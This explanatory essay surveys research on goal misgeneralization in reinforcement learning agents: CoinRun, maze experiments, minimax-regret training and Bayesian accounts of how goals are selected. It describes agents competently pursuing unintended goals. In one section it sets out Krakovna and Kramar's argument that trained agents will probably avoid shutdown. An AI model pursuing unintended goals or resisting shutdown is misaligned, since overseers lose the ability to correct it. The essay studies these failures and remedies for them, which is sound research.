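Fine-tuning on insecure code does not determine how a language model behaves on other subjects. Similarly, training an agent on reward in a simple video game does not determine which goal it learns. Researchers can see what the agent heads for in these games and count how often it gets there. In a new situation, the agent sometimes stays competent but pursues an unintended goal that fit its training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

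### A coin that was always at the end

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

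An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins by accident, so we cannot infer its goal from its score alone. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. A program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 percent, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

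*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment from Langosco and colleagues' similarly titled paper of the same year, using a different training algorithm. The agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have influenced that agent a little.

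When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in only 2 percent of training levels, the agent ran past it far less often in the test, and randomizing more levels reduced this further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level.

"Reach the end" is only one description of the wrong goal. The agent might have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. The network's critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had therefore generalized differently from the same training levels.

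### Goals that fit the training levels

The Bayes-optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest average reward over the training distribution, as in the bandit experiments. If P(ℓ) is the probability of level ℓ in training and V(π; ℓ) is the expected reward of policy π on that level, the average is

`V(π) = Σ_ℓ P(ℓ) · V(π; ℓ)`

When the coin is always at the end, a policy that seeks the coin and a policy that seeks the end take the same route on every training level and earn the same reward. They differ only on levels where P(ℓ) is zero, which contribute nothing to the sum. Both policies are therefore optimal, and even perfect training could produce either. The prior is the distribution of levels, which the researchers fixed before training. Optimality under this prior implies good play on new levels with the coin at the end, which the researchers observed, but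 it doesn't determine how the agent plays when the coin is moved, because those levels lie outside the prior's support.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) call the goals that training leaves open the training-compatible goal set. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the environment. The set contains every list under which the trained agent's action is the best available in every state it visited during training. For CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. Changing the rewards of states that never occurred in training does not remove a goal from the set.

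They use this freedom to argue that a trained agent will probably avoid being shut down in a new situation. Suppose the agent can either shut down, which earns a reward once, or go to one of nine rooms and stay there, earning that room's reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward. If shutting down earns 1 and one room earns 0.05, the room is worth only 0.5, so shutting down is better. Swapping the two rewards makes the room worth 10 and shutting down worth 0.05. Making this swap with each room in turn converts any goal that favors shutdown into nine different goals that favor staying on, so at least 90 percent of the goals favor staying on.

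The proof assumes that no training state is reachable from the new situation, so that the swaps cannot affect training. To turn the share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. This assumption is a prior over goals that does not come from the training distribution. In experiments, agents learn some goals much more often than others. Langosco and colleagues' agents consistently learned the same wrong goal across training runs, although "reach the coin" was also in the set.

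### One separating level in a thousand

Now suppose that one training level in 1,000 has the coin somewhere else. An agent that seeks the end of the level loses one unit of reward on that level and nothing on the other 999, an average loss of 0.001 per level. The optimal agent now seeks the coin, so the Bayesian description yields a prediction about moved coins. But a network whose average reward is within 0.001 of the maximum may still have either goal. If every level has a moved coin after training, a network with the wrong goal loses a full unit per level, a thousand times its average loss in training. The network that had learned nothing about a rare two-headed coin had the same problem.

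The rare level also has little influence on the weights. If each update uses 256 levels, about 77 percent of updates include no separating level. If only one level in 100,000 is separating, this rises to 99.7 percent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of separating levels in training. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best average reward, and α is no larger than ε, then some policy that fully serves the wrong goal is an acceptable result. The theorem does not imply that training will find this policy, because it does not account for what networks learn most easily.

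In practice, the average reward an agent would lose by ignoring the intended goal does not by itself determine whether it learns that goal. In the CoinRun experiment with moved coins in 2 percent of levels, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost only 0.8 percent of the available reward if it had missed moved coins as often as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, in 41 percent of levels. That loss was apparently enough to change what the agent learned, whereas agents in some of the mazes described next needed a much larger share of levels that separate the two goals.

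The training-compatible goal set depends on the trained agent's own actions. If the agent acts optimally on every training level, a single level that separates the two goals is enough to remove "reach the end" from the set. But if an imperfect agent runs past the coin on that rare level, the definition, taken literally, removes the intended goal and keeps "reach the end".

### Training against the worst levels

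An agent's regret on a level is the reward that the best possible policy would earn there minus the reward the agent earns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed minimizing the largest regret instead of maximizing the average reward:

`minimize over π:  max_ℓ [ V*(ℓ) − V(π; ℓ) ]`

where V*(ℓ) is the best achievable reward on level ℓ. In the example, seeking the end has a regret of 1 on the separating level, however rare that level is. They prove that any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average reward on every possible distribution of levels. This holds when the agent can see the whole level, and a weaker bound holds when it cannot.

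Training on the levels with the lowest reward does not work, because an adversary that selects for low reward will choose levels no agent can solve, such as a maze with the cheese walled in. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it, about 80 percent of the stored levels were unsolvable under most settings, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so selecting for high regret does not favor it.

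They tested the idea in three small mazes, two of which have a mouse looking for cheese. In the corner maze, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the wrong goal is to reach the corner. In the dish maze, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish. In the third maze, the agent collects keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. Keys are usually scarce, so an agent that collects as many as it can does well, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests. They varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tested zero and 100 percent for comparison.

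Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mixture. Replay instead stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. Replay with editing also made slightly altered copies of stored levels, but in the main experiments the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. Both replay methods estimated regret either from the best score the agent had reached on a level or from an exact calculation of the best possible score.

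| Training method | Regret estimate | Result on separating levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Learned the right goal only from a share of about 10 percent in the corner and key mazes, and 1 percent in the dish maze |
| Replay | Best past score | Succeeded at 1 percent in the corner maze, but was the least robust replay method overall |
| Replay | Exact | Succeeded at 1 percent in the corner maze |
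| Replay with editing | Best past score | Succeeded at 1 percent in the corner maze, but did worse than ordinary training in the key maze |
| Replay with editing | Exact | Remained robust in all three mazes, down to 1 level in 100,000 |

The agents that failed had learned the wrong goal, since they still did well on ordinary levels and competently went for the corner or the dish on levels where the intended goal was different. In the key maze, the failure came from underestimating regret. An agent rarely achieves a high score by chance when chests are scarce, so the best past score used in the estimate was too low. The most successful method relied on an exact calculation that is seldom available outside such mazes.

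More training helped only a little. In the dish maze with 1 separating level in 1,000, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With rarer separating levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did worse than most of the replay methods had done in 200 million.

These methods still depend on the training data. Replay changes how often the separating levels occur, which is the remedy Li and Teng recommend for rare tasks in prediction, but it cannot add such levels if there are none to begin with. However, when Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move the cheese, agents trained using replay with editing learned the right goal even from an initial distribution with no separating levels.

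### Evidence in training that did not prevent the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose training did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart. The agent moves around a grid with apples, shields and monsters. It gets a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and −1 if a monster catches it while it has no shield. Collecting a shield gives no reward, but a shield destroys a monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

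One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, even though in training it had been rewarded for eating apples and never for picking up shields. Agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random once no monsters were left.

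This is a milder version of the separating level. Rewarding apples and not shields shows what the trainer values, but reward training adjusts the agent's actions without requiring it to work out the trainer's goal. An agent that collects shields whether or not there are monsters loses very little reward if monsters are nearly always there. The trained agent's behavior also fell between the two goals, as it collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would.

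Another agent received the evidence during the test. It had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode, and its input included the rewards it had just received. In training, a partner sometimes showed it the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent kept following even as it received repeated negative rewards, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

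A person would soon stop trusting such a partner. But the partner had always been right in training, so repeated losses while following it lay outside the training distribution. Bayes-optimality for that distribution therefore gives no reason to expect the agent to stop following the partner. The researchers who built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would have to infer how reliable its partner is.

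### What selects the goal

If several goals earn equal reward, something other than the reward must select among them, possibly how the network receives its input. In the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had recorded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once. When they recorded both once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few separating levels. The levels and rewards were unchanged, so the optimal behavior was too.

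Earlier training also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, most of them first for one object and then for another. They then had each agent choose between the objects in all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes it had never seen. The choices were far from random, even though training does not constrain them. A single score per object for each agent was enough to predict, in 90 percent of cases, which object of a new pair the agent would choose more often.

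Preferences from the initial training persisted after the agents trained on another object, and reversing the order of training could change the final preferences substantially. The training distribution in the final stage therefore does not determine the goal. Brown and Young built a simple model of how preferences change during training, and it also predicted the choices of agents trained on types of sequences they had not used to fit it. Shape usually mattered more than color in their experiments. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89 percent of the time. A rule learned from one kind of agent may therefore not apply to another.

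Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, apply the other Bayesian claim about networks, that training itself resembles a posterior update. Their idealized learner gives more weight to policies with low regret, but also to simple ones, in the sense that many nearby settings of the weights behave almost identically. Leaving out smaller terms, it favors the kind of policy with the lowest value of

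`n · G + λ · ln n`

where n is the number of episodes, G is the average regret and λ measures complexity. Suppose that seeking the corner has an average regret of 0.001, that seeking the cheese has none, and that λ is 5 higher for seeking the cheese. The learner then favors the corner until about 55,000 episodes. With an average regret of 0.1, it switches to the cheese after about 280.

Elliott and colleagues trained an agent in a grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place otherwise. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, later headed for the corner region, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally went directly to the cheese. At each transition, regret fell sharply and estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. An agent can thus pursue a goal like "go to the corner" before it learns the intended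 one, even when most training levels separate the two. Using the theory to predict the order of the stages requires a measure of complexity that the distribution of levels does not provide.

### Silent about goals, or a guide to the data

One reading of these results is that the Bayesian description does not specify which goal an agent will learn. It ranks policies by their reward on the training distribution, so it does not distinguish between two policies with equal reward there. This reading is correct for CoinRun. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own account, which shows that either goal could result from training but not which one will.

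A good Bayesian would arguably notice the ambiguity. An agent that considered both goals equally likely would expect a reward of 0.5 from running past a moved coin, since that earns 1 only if the goal is to reach the end. If it could fetch the coin first and still reach the end with probability 0.9, it would expect 0.9 under either goal. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, similarly argue that an agent trained on a limited number of levels should treat a new level as partly hidden, even if it can see the whole screen. Their method of training several agents and combining them improved results on new levels in a set of similar games.

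Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that hedges in this way. It examined new levels without receiving any reward, formed two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, and maximized the average of the two. It got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels, compared with 59.13 percent for the ordinary agent. The figure rose to 71.70 percent when a person picked the right hypothesis, which takes one bit of information, and the agent trained further on it. The method is proprietary, so the result is hard to check. This hedging also requires the designers to add a prior over rewards. Ordinary training on CoinRun never rewards hedging, so there is no reason to expect the trained network to do it.

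On the other reading, the description is useful because it identifies the training data that would settle the goal. Policies that pursue the two goals must earn different rewards on that data, so another million levels with the coin at the end would not help. The pressure toward the right goal is the frequency of levels that separate the two goals, multiplied by the reward that a policy with the wrong goal loses on them. This correctly predicts that moving some coins will help and that replaying high-regret levels will help more. It does not predict the share of such levels required, which was at most 2 percent in CoinRun and about 10 percent in the corner maze.

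The useful reading also assumes that someone can produce the separating situations and reward the agent correctly in them, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both as assumptions. This is easy when the designer only has to move a coin. It is harder for the scheduling assistant that Shah and colleagues imagine, which was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic on a user who always met friends in restaurants. Its training is consistent with both booking restaurants and arranging the meetings the user wants. A pandemic would separate these goals, but few designers in 2019 would have thought to include one.
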